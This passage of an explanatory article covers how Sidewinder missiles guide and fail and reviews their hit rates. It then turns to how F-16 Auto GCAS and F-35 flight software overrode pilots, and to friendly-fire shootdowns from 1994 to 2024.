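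Detectors also became more sensitive. The first Sidewinders responded only to very hot engine parts and exhaust, so pilots had to fire from behind the target. Cooling the detector lets it pick up the weaker heat of an aircraft's skin, which air friction warms in flight. The AIM-9L, in full production by 1977, was the first Sidewinder that pilots could fire from any direction, including head-on.

### Steering to meet the target

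The Sidewinder steers by a method called proportional navigation. Whenever the direction to the target starts to rotate, the missile turns in proportion to the rate of rotation until the direction is steady again. Sailors use the same principle to avoid collisions, since two ships will collide if the direction from one to the other stays the same as they get closer. The simplest way to steer is to point the missile at the target and chase it, but that wastes energy because the missile keeps turning as the target moves.

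Suppose a target crosses the missile's line of sight at 250 metres a second and the missile flies at 500. To keep the line of sight from rotating, the missile must also move across it at 250 metres a second, which is half the missile's speed. The sine of 30 degrees is one half, so the missile must fly 30 degrees ahead of the target. It can find this angle without measuring the target's range or speed, by turning until the line of sight stops rotating.

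Because the missile's nose points ahead of the target, the seeker has to point to one side. The seeker sits on a pivoting mount and loses the target if the mount can't turn far enough or fast enough to follow.

The Sidewinder's designers fed the detector's signal into the pilot's headset, where it makes a growl known as the tone. A tone means the seeker is receiving heat from something, but not that the missile can reach the source. In Vietnam, many American pilots fired as soon as they heard a tone, often at angles where the target's exhaust soon left the seeker's view. Instructors later taught pilots to move first to a position from which the missile could keep tracking.

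### How a shot fails

| What goes wrong | Kind of failure | What the pilot hears or sees before launch | What the pilot sees after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pilot fires outside the missile's range or angle limits | Wrong input if the pilot could have known, otherwise design limit | Often a normal tone, though a modern display may show no SHOOT cue | The missile flies normally but falls short or can't turn tightly enough |
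| The seeker is tracking the sun, a bright cloud or hot ground | Design limit | A tone that can sound like an aircraft's | The missile curves away from the target |
| The seeker is tracking another aircraft | Wrong input if the pilot chose that aircraft, design limit if the seeker switched to it | A normal tone | The missile flies normally and hits the wrong aircraft |
| A flare or jammer misleads the seeker | Deception | A normal tone if the opponent acts after launch | The missile heads for the flare or wanders |
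| The target leaves the seeker's view or enters cloud | Design limit | A normal tone | The missile flies on without guidance |
| A part of the guidance system breaks | Fault | Sometimes a weak tone or none, often nothing unusual | The missile flies straight on or erratically |
| The fuze fails | Fault | Nothing unusual | The missile passes close to the target or strikes it without exploding |

The tone before launch can sound the same in nearly every case, so it gives the pilot little warning. After launch, a missile that has lost its target looks much like one with a broken part. The pilot usually sees only a smoke trail. Later Sidewinders leave less smoke so that the enemy is less likely to notice them, but this also makes it harder for the pilot who fired to see where the missile went.

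The first mass-produced Sidewinder, the AIM-9B, could lock onto the sun, so pilots were told to fire it with the sun behind them or to one side. Pilots also had trouble telling a target's tone from other tones. A review of 71 attempts to fire a later model, the AIM-9E, in 1972 listed this confusion among the causes of failure, along with weak tones, poor training, launches outside the limits and missiles that flew on unguided.

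Most Sidewinders have a proximity fuze, a sensor that sets off the warhead when the missile passes close to the target. In 1958, a Taiwanese Sidewinder lodged in a Chinese MiG-17 without exploding, and the pilot flew home with it. According to one history, Soviet engineers built their own heat-seeking missile by copying this one. According to another, they copied an unexploded missile that had fallen near the Chinese city of Wenzhou.

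A ground crew's mistake can also ruin a shot. Early Sidewinders had a safety device that turned the exhaust sideways so that the missile would stay in place if its motor ignited by accident. Ground crews sometimes forgot to remove it. When a pilot then fired, the missile stayed on the aircraft and its exhaust burned the wing. The US Navy withdrew the device after losing three aircraft this way. The device had worked as designed each time, so these were wrong-input failures.

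Pilots can fire some newer missiles at a target that the seeker cannot yet detect. The aircraft gives the missile a direction or updates it by datalink, and the seeker locks on in flight. The pilot therefore gets no lock-on tone before firing. If a second aircraft is near the target, the pilot has to rely on the seeker locking on to the right one.

### Flares and how seekers reject them

A decoy flare is a small charge that an aircraft ejects, and it burns much hotter than jet exhaust. An early seeker had one detector and formed no image, so a flare in its view added a second signal, and the missile tended to steer towards the stronger one. Spoked discs made this worse because the signal was weakest near the centre of the disc, where the aircraft's image sat when the missile was on course. As the flare fell behind the aircraft, its image moved away from the centre and its signal grew. The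 missile turned towards the flare, and by the time the flare burned out, the aircraft had often left the seeker's view.

Later seekers can distinguish aircraft from flares in several ways. Some have two detectors that measure heat at different ranges of wavelength. One responds mostly to the exhaust and the other to the aircraft's body, so an aircraft appears at a slightly different point in each, while a flare appears at the same point in both. Other seekers rely on the fact that a flare slows abruptly after it leaves the aircraft. They can store the target's last position and reject a source that moves away from it too fast. An imaging seeker can also reject a source that is too small or has the wrong shape.

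These tests all rely on measured differences between flares and aircraft. One way they can fail is by accepting a flare that resembles an aircraft more than the flares used in the seeker's trials did, so manufacturers have made flares that match an aircraft's heat more closely. In trials of the AIM-9P, an older export model, the missile reportedly rejected American flares but followed Soviet ones, which burned differently. Earlier trials against only American flares had made the seeker look more reliable than it was.

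A seeker may also reject the real target. An aircraft looks smaller and dimmer when cloud partly hides it, and its image changes quickly as the missile gets close. Suppose a seeker checks its target 200 times during a flight, and each check has a 1 in 1,000 chance of wrongly rejecting it. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong rejection is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18 percent. Designers can require several failed checks in a row before the seeker drops a target, but the seeker will then also follow a flare for longer.

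Infrared jammers mislead a missile's seeker from aboard the aircraft. Early jammers sent out infrared pulses that disrupted the timing a disc seeker used to work out the target's direction, so the missile wandered. An imaging seeker doesn't depend on that timing, so a simple jammer may only make the aircraft look brighter to it. Newer jammers aim a laser at the approaching missile to blind its seeker. The pilot who fired the missile can't tell from its path alone whether a jammer or a broken part made it wander.

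### How the stages multiply

A shot succeeds only if every stage does. Suppose pilots fire within the limits and at the right source 80 percent of the time, the seeker holds the target to the end in 80 percent of those shots, and the fuze and warhead work in 85 percent of the remaining shots. The overall success rate is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.85, or about 54 percent. Nearly half the shots fail, even though each stage works at least 80 percent of the time. To raise the overall rate to 80 percent, each stage would have to succeed about 93 percent of the time.

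The same missile can have very different hit rates with different crews. If pilots meet the launch conditions only 30 percent of the time and everything else stays the same, the hit rate falls to 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.85, or about 20 percent.

A second missile helps if it isn't likely to fail for the same reason as the first. If each missile has a 54 percent chance of success and their failures are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 79 percent. But if a cloud hid the target from the first missile, it will probably hide it from a second heat-seeking missile too. A radar-guided missile is then a better second choice because it doesn't rely on heat.

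### Hit rates from Vietnam to 2026

| Conflict and missile | Shots | Result | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam, all Sidewinders | 452 | 80 aircraft shot down | 18% |
| Vietnam, AIM-9E, January–October 1972 | 71 | 6 aircraft shot down, 1 more hit | 8% shot down, 10% hit |
| Vietnam, AIM-9J, from September 1972 | 31 | About 4 aircraft shot down | 13% |
| Falklands, AIM-9L, 1982 | 24 | 21 hits, 19 aircraft destroyed | 88% hits, 79% destroyed |
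| North America, AIM-9X, February 2023 | 5 | 4 objects shot down | 80% |

*The last row assumes one hit for each object. The count of 19 aircraft in the Falklands includes one that a Sidewinder damaged and Argentine gunners then shot down by mistake.*

The AIM-9L was a better missile, but the rise from 18 to 88 percent overstates the improvement because the first figure counts aircraft shot down and the second counts hits. Two Argentine aircraft each took two hits, so the comparable figure for the Falklands is 79 percent. Success rates are also higher when counted by engagement instead of by missile. The AIM-9J shot down an aircraft with 13 percent of its missiles but in 33 percent of its engagements, since pilots often fired more than once.

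Conditions in the Falklands and Vietnam differed even more. The Falklands' cold skies made the hot exhaust of Argentine jets stand out. Air forces hurried to fit flares to their aircraft after the war, which suggests that few Argentine jets had carried them. In Vietnam, targets often turned hard, whereas the overoptimistic prewar tests had mostly used drones that flew high and did not manoeuvre. A hit rate depends on the crews, the targets and the weather as well as the missile, so the Falklands figure would not have been a safe prediction for the next war either.

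Of the three Sidewinders that missed in the Falklands, one was fired from too far away, one malfunctioned, and one lost its target in cloud. Three misses are too few to show which cause was the most common, but the first shows that a much improved seeker still depended on the pilot's judgement of range.

Comparisons within one war are fairer but still have problems. Histories put the 1972 hit rate of the US Navy's AIM-9G at 46 percent, compared with 10 percent for the Air Force's AIM-9E. The Navy had also started its Topgun school, which trained crews in air combat, so the missile, the training or both could explain the gap. The 46 percent is also uncertain, because one count credits the AIM-9G with 21 aircraft and another with 14. The Air Force's hit rate rose from 8 to 13 percent when it changed from the AIM-9E to the AIM-9J, but luck could explain the rise. The AIM-9J shot down four aircraft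 in 31 shots, and a missile no better than the AIM-9E would do at least that well about one time in four.

Besides different types of Sidewinder, the heat-seeking missiles used in Vietnam included the Air Force's AIM-4 Falcon. Only 9 percent of the Falcon's 54 shots between 1965 and 1968 brought down aircraft. It had no proximity fuze, so it had to hit the target directly, while a Sidewinder could succeed with a near miss. Comparing the two missiles' seekers by kills alone would therefore underrate the Falcon's.

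Later conflicts provide little evidence of hit rates. Histories credit the AIM-9M with ten kills in the 1991 Gulf War, and Romanian F-16s shot down three Russian drones with AIM-9X missiles in July 2026, but a hit rate can't be calculated from either count without the number of missiles fired. The five shots in February 2023 are too few to measure reliability, because a missile that hits half the time would still hit with at least four of five shots about 20% of the time. The targets, a balloon and three small objects, also did not manoeuvre like fighters.

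### The Syrian Su-22 in 2017

On 18 June 2017, Lieutenant Commander Michael Tremel of the US Navy fired an AIM-9X near Raqqa at a Syrian Su-22 attack jet that had just released weapons close to American-backed forces. The missile missed, and Tremel then fired a radar-guided AIM-120, which hit the jet. The Syrian pilot ejected.

That September, Tremel described the engagement at a convention of naval aviators. TWZ's *Here's The Definitive Account Of The Syrian Su-22 Shoot Down* reports that he locked the missile onto the Su-22 from behind, and that the missile left the wing trailing smoke but soon disappeared. *'A Different Feeling'* (Hodge Seck, 2017) reports that Tremel lost sight of the smoke trail and had "no idea what happened to the missile". Neither account mentions any warning before launch. The Navy told TWZ that it could not release the cockpit recordings.

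The only flares in the pilots' account are the ones Tremel released as warnings during three close passes in front of the Su-22. Task & Purpose, a military news site, nevertheless stated as fact that the Su-22's flares drew the missile away, which this evidence does not establish. Some commentators have suggested that American engineers had prepared the AIM-9X for American flares and not for Russian-made ones. The AIM-9P tests suggest that this could happen, but they do not show that it happened over Raqqa.

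TWZ thinks it more likely that the missile malfunctioned, because nobody on the panel mentioned Syrian flares and because hard manoeuvres and carrier landings put heavy wear on missiles. The panel's silence counts somewhat against the flare theory, since the pilots described the rest of the encounter in detail. But they were speaking in public about an event whose recordings were secret, so they may have left things out. There is no direct evidence of a malfunction either. A fault, a deception and a lost lock could all have looked the same to Tremel, and he had no reason to wait to find out which it was. His second missile used radar, so whatever had misled a heat seeker was less likely to affect it.

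### Lake Huron in 2023

On 12 February 2023, a few days after an F-22 shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon, an F-16 fired an AIM-9X at an unidentified object over Lake Huron. The missile missed, and a second one hit. Fox News first reported the miss, and General Mark Milley, the most senior US military officer, confirmed it two days later. He said the missile had "landed harmlessly" in the lake (Copp, 2023, *Fox News reported a missile missed a UFO*). *F-16 Missile Missed 'Object' Shot Down Over Lake Huron* (2023) reported that he also called it the only miss among that month's four shootdowns.

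Officials did not explain the miss in these statements. AviationPros quotes Milley as saying only that the military tracked the missile "all the way down". *1st missile fired at object shot down over Lake Huron missed* (Cohen and Herb, 2023) reports that General Glen VanHerck, who commanded North American air defence, said the object's small size made it hard to acquire and target. He said this on the day of the shootdown, before the miss was public, so his remark describes the general difficulty of the task and is not an official finding about the first missile.

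His remark supports a plausible theory. A statement quoted by Defense Daily describes the AIM-9X as a missile that "sees contrast", meaning the difference in heat between an object and its surroundings. A small object without a hot engine might offer too little contrast for the seeker to keep tracking it, which would be a design-limit failure. But a second missile of the same type hit the same object, so this type of missile could track it in at least some conditions. The first missile may equally have had a faulty part, or the pilot may have fired it from a worse position.

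TWZ later published a photograph of one of the F-16s with an empty missile station under its wing, which shows that this aircraft fired. Investigators would need data from the seeker or the aircraft's recordings to find the cause.

Milley said the military had worked out the missiles' maximum effective range and the likely debris field before each shot, and made sure the airspace was clear. A missile that has lost its target keeps flying and could home in on the heat of another aircraft in its path.

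## When the aircraft overrides or ignores the pilot

Some pilots fail to pull up after an attack because they have lost consciousness, misjudge which way is up or are still watching the target. On many F-16s, the automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) then steers the aircraft away from the ground, though the pilot can override it. In two F-35A crashes, in October 2022 and January 2025, flight-control software overrode the pilot because it was using false data, and both pilots had to eject.

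Flying a working aircraft into the ground is called controlled flight into terrain. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 26 percent of aircraft losses and 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths to it. Its share of deaths is probably higher than its share of losses because pilots who don't know the ground is close have no reason to eject, as they would after an engine failure. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), which helped develop Auto GCAS, gives the same share of deaths but puts ground collisions at about half of F-16 losses.

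### From prediction to recovery

Auto GCAS runs in the background during the flight. Thuloweit, in *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, and Shapiro, in *Point of Recovery*, both writing for the Air Force, describe how it works:

1. The software predicts the aircraft's path from its GPS position, altitude and motion.
2. It compares the path with a profile of the ground, drawn from a stored map of terrain heights.
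3. If a crash looks likely, it prompts the pilot to pull up.
4. If the pilot does not react, it takes control when the predicted path touches the terrain profile.
5. It rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g until the aircraft is clear of the ground.
6. It hands control back to the pilot.

The last moment for a recovery depends on how much height the aircraft loses while pulling out. At *v* metres a second, a 5 g pull curves the flight path with a radius of roughly *v*²/(4 × 9.8) metres, since one of the five g offsets the aircraft's weight. At 250 metres a second, the radius is about 1,600 metres. The height lost in levelling out from a dive at angle *θ* is the radius multiplied by (1 − cos *θ*), or about 470 metres from a 45-degree dive. If the roll and the start of the pull take one second, the aircraft drops another 180 metres, so the recovery must begin at least 650 metres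 above the ground. From a 60-degree dive, it must begin at about 1,000 metres.

### Why it waits

Shapiro lists three requirements for the system, in order of priority. First, it must do no harm, which means it must not cause a loss of control, exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot, or endanger either. Second, it must not interfere with low flying, ground attack, air combat or close formation. Third, it must prevent collisions.

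This order makes sense because pilots rarely need the system. AFRL counted ten F-16s saved between 2014 and July 2020. With about 600 aircraft equipped, that is roughly one rescue for every 350 aircraft-years of service. If each jet flew 200 times a year, about one flight in 70,000 would need a rescue. A system that took over without cause on only one flight in 1,000 would make about 70 unwanted recoveries for each rescue. Some would happen in close formation, where a sudden 5 g pull could cause a collision.

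The second requirement forces the system to act late. Suppose a pilot attacking in the 45-degree dive starts the same recovery by hand at 800 metres. The aircraft clears the ground by about 150 metres, so the pilot needs no help. With a two-second safety margin, Auto GCAS would take over at about 1,000 metres and spoil every such attack. Because it waits until 650 metres, it does not interrupt this pilot but still saves one who has passed out.

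Waiting leaves less room for error. If the system overestimates the aircraft's height by 100 metres, it starts the recovery 100 metres too low. Designers can allow extra clearance for such errors, but then the system acts earlier and interrupts more pilots. The margin can be small. In its first rescue in service, Auto GCAS recovered an aircraft from a steep strafing attack just over 500 feet (150 metres) above the ground, according to Air Force Magazine.

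### Test flights and rescues

The Air Force almost went without Auto GCAS. Engineers had a working version in the early 1990s, but the programme stopped because of a flawed analysis of accident data. In 2003, Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, found that the data listed accidents without the flying hours needed to calculate rates. He added the hours and concluded that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft happened because pilots reacted too slowly or were incapacitated, not because of combat or mechanical failure. A crash in 2001 had already killed test pilot Aaron George and photographer Judson Brohmer in an F-16 without Auto GCAS. The commander of George's old squadron later said the system could have saved them.

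According to the Air Force, as reported by Shapiro, the test campaign ended in 2010 after 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. That is about 16 recoveries per flight, so the test pilots must have triggered them on purpose. The tests are strong evidence that the manoeuvre works in the conditions the testers chose, although a run without failures only puts an upper limit on the failure rate.

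AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Neither count is dated, so the difference may be a single later rescue. In 2016, the Air Force expected the system to save 10 lives over the F-16's remaining service life, and both pilot counts already exceed that.

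AFRL also claims that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 percent of F-16 deaths caused by flying into terrain. The count of rescues can't confirm this, because it leaves out equipped aircraft that hit the ground anyway. If 11 aircraft were saved, the success rate would be 92 percent with one crash and 73 percent with four.

The best-documented rescue was over the American Southwest on 5 May 2016. A foreign trainee with the call sign Ocho lost consciousness in a turn of more than 8 g. His vision usually narrowed first, but this time he had no warning. His F-16 fell from more than 3 miles to below 4,400 feet while his instructor, Major Luke O'Sullivan, shouted "recover" over the radio. According to Shapiro, the jet was less than four seconds from the ground when it rolled upright and pulled up.

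Ocho woke to O'Sullivan's voice, was confused for about a second and then pulled up, but the system had already started the recovery. O'Sullivan could not tell from his own cockpit whether the student or the software had saved the aircraft. The two men found out from the recording of Ocho's head-up display. Other rescues need the same kind of check before anyone credits them to the software, since a pilot's own last-moment recovery can look much the same from outside.

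### How pilots came to trust it

Fighter Sweep, a site about military aviation, describes an earlier F-16 system that could only warn the pilot. It usually warned late, and it produced nuisance alarms and false calls to pull up. Pilots can ignore a false alarm, but an unwanted automatic recovery takes control from them for a few seconds, so they have more reason to object.

*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2016) examined what made test pilots trust Auto GCAS. Software free of nuisance activations, a recovery like the one a pilot would choose, and training that demonstrated the system's reliability all contributed to their trust. A familiar manoeuvre probably also helps pilots recognise that the system has taken over and that the controls have not failed.

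These test pilots had helped to develop the system, according to a related case study by Ho, Skoog and colleagues, and many had probably seen it recover an aircraft. An ordinary squadron pilot may never see it work. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) usefully complements the case study with interviews of operational F-16 pilots during the first year of a field study. Researchers also wanted to reduce whatever keeps pilots from matching their trust to the system's actual reliability, according to Wright-Patterson AFB's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems*.

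Rescued pilots are a biased source on the system's reliability. One pilot it saved over the Mediterranean wrote to thank its developers, but a pilot whose attack it had spoiled would have had less reason to write. The official totals count rescues but not nuisance activations, so they don't show how often the system intervenes without cause. After the failure-free tests, faults did appear in service, and in 2016 Thuloweit reported that the test squadron was still checking fixes for them.

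According to Lockheed Martin, Auto GCAS protects pilots without any action from them, but they can override it. An override is useful if the system has the wrong terrain map or aircraft position. But a disoriented pilot may cancel a correct recovery, sure that it is a mistake. Putting the override on a separate switch would reduce that risk, because pushing the stick in panic would not cancel the recovery.

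### Crashes it could not prevent

Captain Hsin Po-yi's F-16V disappeared off the east coast of Taiwan on the night of 6 January 2026. FlightGlobal's *Taiwan urges faster Auto-GCAS installation after F-16V disappears* reports that he had described a mission computer fault that kept him from seeing his flight path or telling his altitude. The aircraft did not have the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) because Taiwan's older F-16s have analogue flight controls, and connecting the system to them requires new wiring and a special computer.

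The loss added to pressure to install Auto GCAS, but the system might not have saved this aircraft. Huang Yang-te, a former F-16 instructor, pointed out in NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) that it relies on data from the mission computer and can't work if that computer fails. A single fault could therefore disable both the pilot's instruments and the system meant to protect a pilot who can't read them.

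Auto GCAS would have been more likely to help in earlier Taiwanese crashes. NOWnews reports that an F-16 hit a mountain in 2018 after controllers gave faulty guidance, and that pilots lost consciousness before fatal crashes in 2020 and 2022. In December 2025, another pilot passed out, and his aircraft fell from 20,000 to 6,000 feet before a wingman's calls woke him.

Auto GCAS is spreading to more aircraft. The United States released new flight-control software for Taiwan's F-16s in July 2026, and both countries are testing it, according to 自由時報's *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (2026). Israel's F-16s will also receive the system, NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports. The US Navy will begin fitting it to Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs,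 EA-18s*.

Auto GCAS does not prevent collisions between aircraft, which AFRL blames for about 24 percent of F-16 losses. AFRL has flight-tested a combined system that prevents both ground and midair collisions, but it needs a fast, encrypted datalink so that aircraft can exchange positions. When AFRL described the project, no suitable link was available for operational use.

Auto GCAS also needs an aircraft that responds to its flight controls. F-35s have carried the system since 2019, but an automatic pull-up can't help if the flight-control software is moving the control surfaces the wrong way.

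### Hill, October 2022

An F-35A failed to follow its pilot's commands while landing at Hill Air Force Base in Utah on 19 October 2022. The U.S. Air Force's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* (2023) explains that software turns the pilot's stick movements into commands for the control surfaces, using a model of how the aircraft will respond at its current speed, height and angle to the airflow. The software calculates these conditions from air pressure measured by sensors on both sides of the aircraft.

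The jet was third in a formation of four and flew through the turbulent wake of the aircraft ahead for about three seconds. The software rejected the readings from the left probe, and the pilot received a warning that the air data had degraded. The right probe's readings then went in and out of the accepted range, and each time the software switched between its primary and backup sources.

The software added a correction at each switch to keep the controls from jerking, and each correction normally faded over four seconds. But the switches came so quickly that each new correction was added to what remained of the earlier ones. If each correction starts at 10 units, fades evenly and points the same way, the total reaches 37.5 units after five switches half a second apart. In the real aircraft, the calculated angle to the airflow ended up more than 40 degrees from the true one.

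| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 18:08:27 | The jet enters the wake |
| 18:08:29 | The pilot receives the air-data warning |
| 18:08:30 | The jet leaves the wake, and the pilot selects full afterburner to abort the landing |
| 18:08:33 | The jet banks sharply to the left |
| 18:08:34 | The jet departs from controlled flight |
| 18:08:36 | The pilot ejects about 200 feet above the ground |

The pilot added power and moved the stick against the roll, but neither worked. A test pilot watching from the ground saw the control surfaces making large, rapid movements while the jet's nose pointed 30 to 40 degrees to the side of its direction of travel. The software normally limits that angle to 8 degrees during landing. When investigators reproduced the probe failures in a simulator, the simulated jet went out of control every time, and stronger attempts to regain control made the problem worse.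 The pilot survived with minor injuries, but the crash destroyed the aircraft, which Air Combat Command valued at about $166.3 million.

The board named the pilot's spacing as a contributing factor. He was following the jet ahead by about 3,600 feet, although local rules required 9,000 in the light wind that day. A wingman had heard that the wider spacing was in force but did not pass it on. The board thought the pilot should have known from the reported wind anyway.

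That criticism is fair, but it does not explain why the software failed. The spacing rule was meant to protect pilots from a wake that could roll their aircraft close to the ground, and most of the F-35 pilots the board interviewed had flown through wakes without trouble. The sensors and flight controls worked as designed, so this was a design-limit failure. F-35s had flown more than 600,000 hours before the failure first appeared.

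### Eielson, January 2025

The pilot at Eielson Air Force Base in Alaska had much more time. According to the Air Force's investigation, published in August 2025, his F-35A's landing gear did not retract fully after take-off on 28 January. When he lowered it again, the nose wheel stuck at an angle. He stayed near the base and spent about 50 minutes on a conference call with Lockheed Martin engineers.

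The pilot then made two touch-and-go landings, hoping to straighten the wheel. After the second, the main landing gear did not extend fully because ice had formed in its hydraulic system. The weight-on-wheels sensors indicated that the jet was on the ground, so the software switched to its ground control mode. The jet became uncontrollable in the air, and the pilot ejected.

Investigators found that about a third of the hydraulic fluid in the nose gear and the right main gear was water. The frozen landing gear led to a loss of control because the software registered a stuck strut as a sign that the aircraft had landed. After the software changed modes, the pilot had no effective way to correct it. Before the second touch-and-go, he could still have made a full-stop landing or ejected under control.

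Lockheed Martin had warned in a maintenance newsletter nine months earlier that extreme cold could cause these sensors to give false readings and make the aircraft hard to control. The investigators concluded that if the people on the call had consulted the newsletter, they would probably have recommended landing or ejecting instead of the second touch-and-go.

### What an override can do

| | Auto GCAS | F-35A at Hill | F-35A at Eielson |
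|---|---|---|---|
| What the software needed to know | The aircraft's path and the height of the ground | Speed, height and angle to the airflow | Whether the jet was flying |
| How it obtained or checked this | Compared GPS position and altitude with a terrain map | Rejected readings outside set limits and used a backup | Relied on landing-gear sensors that ice could mislead together |
| Result of bad data | No recovery, a late one or an unwanted one | Wrong commands to the control surfaces | Ground mode in flight |
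| What the pilot could do | Override the system | Add power, then eject | Land or eject before the mode change, only eject after it |

When its data are missing, Auto GCAS can stay inactive while the pilot keeps flying as before, but flight-control software has to keep working. According to NOWnews, the F-16 is unstable by design, so its computer has to adjust the control surfaces constantly to keep it flying. Switching off the software in such a fighter would cause a crash, so an override has to give the pilot another working control mode.

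At Hill, even that would probably have come too late. The pilot had five seconds between the warning and the loss of control, and the warning did not show that the corrections were adding up. The software needed a safeguard, such as a limit on the total correction or a rule that kept it on the backup source until the right probe had given steady readings for several seconds. The backup may be less accurate, but a small, steady error is much easier to fly with than one that grows to 40 degrees.

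At Eielson, a switch that kept the jet in flight mode might have helped, because the crew had almost an hour to prepare. But a pilot who forgot to turn it off after landing could lose functions needed on the ground. An automatic height check would avoid that problem, because a jet hundreds of feet above the runway can't be on the ground, whatever its wheel sensors indicate. Checking speed alone would not be enough, since a jet is still moving at close to flying speed when its wheels touch the runway.

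## Friendly aircraft shot down despite human checks

At Hill and Eielson, flight-control software acted on false data and the pilots could not correct it. Requiring a person to approve each shot should catch such errors before anyone fires, but people approved the shots that brought down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters in 1994, a Royal Air Force Tornado in 2003 and a US Navy F/A-18F Super Hornet in 2024, and apparently also three US Air Force F-15Es in March 2026. Fighter pilots can check a target by flying closer and looking, but the missile crew on the ground in 2003 and the cruiser's crew in 2024 had to rely on their displays, radios and what they already knew about the traffic.

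### Two Black Hawks over Iraq, 1994

After the 1991 Gulf War, American, British, French and Turkish forces kept Iraqi aircraft out of northern Iraq. On the morning of 14 April 1994, two American F-15C fighters entered this no-fly zone and picked up two low, slow aircraft on radar about 40 nautical miles away. The two aircraft were Black Hawk helicopters carrying members of the allied mission and Kurdish passengers.

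The F-15s sent two kinds of coded signal to check whether the aircraft were friendly. The first required a reply code that was different inside the zone than outside it. Nobody had told the Army crews this, so their transponders sent the wrong code. The second, the encrypted Mode 4, should have worked, but the lead pilot saw a friendly reply for only about a second, and a later attempt got no reply. Investigators never fully explained why Mode 4 failed.

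The pilots believed theirs were the first allied aircraft in the zone that day. The task force's rules kept other aircraft out until fighters had searched the area, and the pilots' mission notes did not show the helicopters' flight. In practice, Army helicopters often went in first. The crew of the AWACS radar aircraft had already talked to the helicopters and tracked them as friendly. When the lead pilot reported his contact, the controller answered that he saw nothing there. A few minutes later he reported radar returns in that place but did not mention the helicopters.

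The lead pilot then flew past the helicopters to look, about 1,000 feet to one side and 500 feet above them, at around 450 knots. If the Black Hawks were flying at 130 knots, he was within a kilometre of them for only about 11 seconds. He called them Hinds, the Soviet-made attack helicopters that Iraq flew, and asked his wingman to confirm. The wingman made his own pass and answered that he saw two. The lead pilot took this as confirmation, but the wingman later told investigators he had meant only that he could see two helicopters. Each pilot fired one missile, and all 26 people aboard the Black Hawks died.

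About eight minutes passed between the first radar contact and the shots, a long time for air combat. The helicopters could neither escape nor threaten the fighters at that moment, so the pilots could have made a second, slower pass at little risk. Several people could have stopped the attack. The controller could have mentioned the Black Hawks, the wingman could have said he was unsure of the type, and the lead pilot could have asked who else was flying.

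The Air Force's accident investigation board found failures at several levels, which Defense Secretary William Perry summarized in July 1994: the pilots had misidentified the helicopters, the AWACS crew had not stepped in, the task force had not fitted helicopter flights into its other operations, and the IFF equipment had failed. GAO reviewed the investigation in 1997 and noted that the board's report had not discussed that the pilots should have reported an unknown aircraft to a senior officer aboard the AWACS, who could have told them to wait. Only the officer in charge of the AWACS controllers faced a court martial, which acquitted him.

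### A Tornado returning to Kuwait, 2003

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a few days into the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down an RAF Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. A Patriot battery's radar detects objects in the air, and its computer classifies them.

The computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on a radar's transmissions. An aircraft descending towards a battery can follow a similar path. In findings published in 2004, the British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry concluded that the classification criteria were too broad for the situation because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The software worked as designed, so the misclassification was a design-limit failure.

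The battery also received no friendly reply. The board thought the Tornado's IFF equipment had probably lost power, but could not be certain. Tests showed that some faults in the equipment would produce no cockpit warning, which fits Gadsden and Outteridge's finding that the crew did not know about the fault. The battery lacked the codes for an unencrypted IFF mode that might have given it a second chance to recognise the aircraft, but if the transponder had no power, it would not have replied in that mode either.

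The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. Their display showed an anti-radiation missile heading for their radar, and the rules of engagement let them fire in self-defence. They had learned to recognise general types of threat, but not which were likely in Iraq. An anti-radiation missile normally needs an aircraft to launch it, and Iraq's air force was not flying. That should have made the label look doubtful, but this is hard to work out in a minute when expecting to be hit.

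A headquarters with a wider picture of the air traffic could have corrected the crew, but the battery lacked its usual voice and data links to its battalion because the communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. Waiting might also have saved the Tornado. The board thought the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

The board blamed a combination of the classification criteria, the rules of engagement, the crew's training, the missing communications links and the Tornado's own IFF. A US Defense Science Board task force that reviewed the Patriot's performance in 2005 put more weight on how the Army used the system. It reported that the system's operation was largely automatic and that operators had learned to trust the software. The task force thought this suited a heavy missile attack, but in 2003 there were thousands of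 friendly flights and few enemy missiles.

### A Super Hornet near its own carrier, 2024

On the night of 21 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at two Super Hornets returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first missile destroyed a jet that had been refuelling other aircraft, after its two crew members ejected. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths (roughly 20 to 40 metres) behind the other jet. The cruiser's crew also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire at it. The Navy released its investigation in December 2025. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* and a report in the military newspaper Air Force Times describe the investigation in detail.

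Houthi forces in Yemen had fired drones and anti-ship cruise missiles at the carrier's group that night, after American strikes on Houthi targets. The Gettysburg was in charge of the group's air defence. Its crew first tagged the two jets as "unknown" instead of friendly, and by the time they fired, they had identified the first jet as an anti-ship cruise missile.

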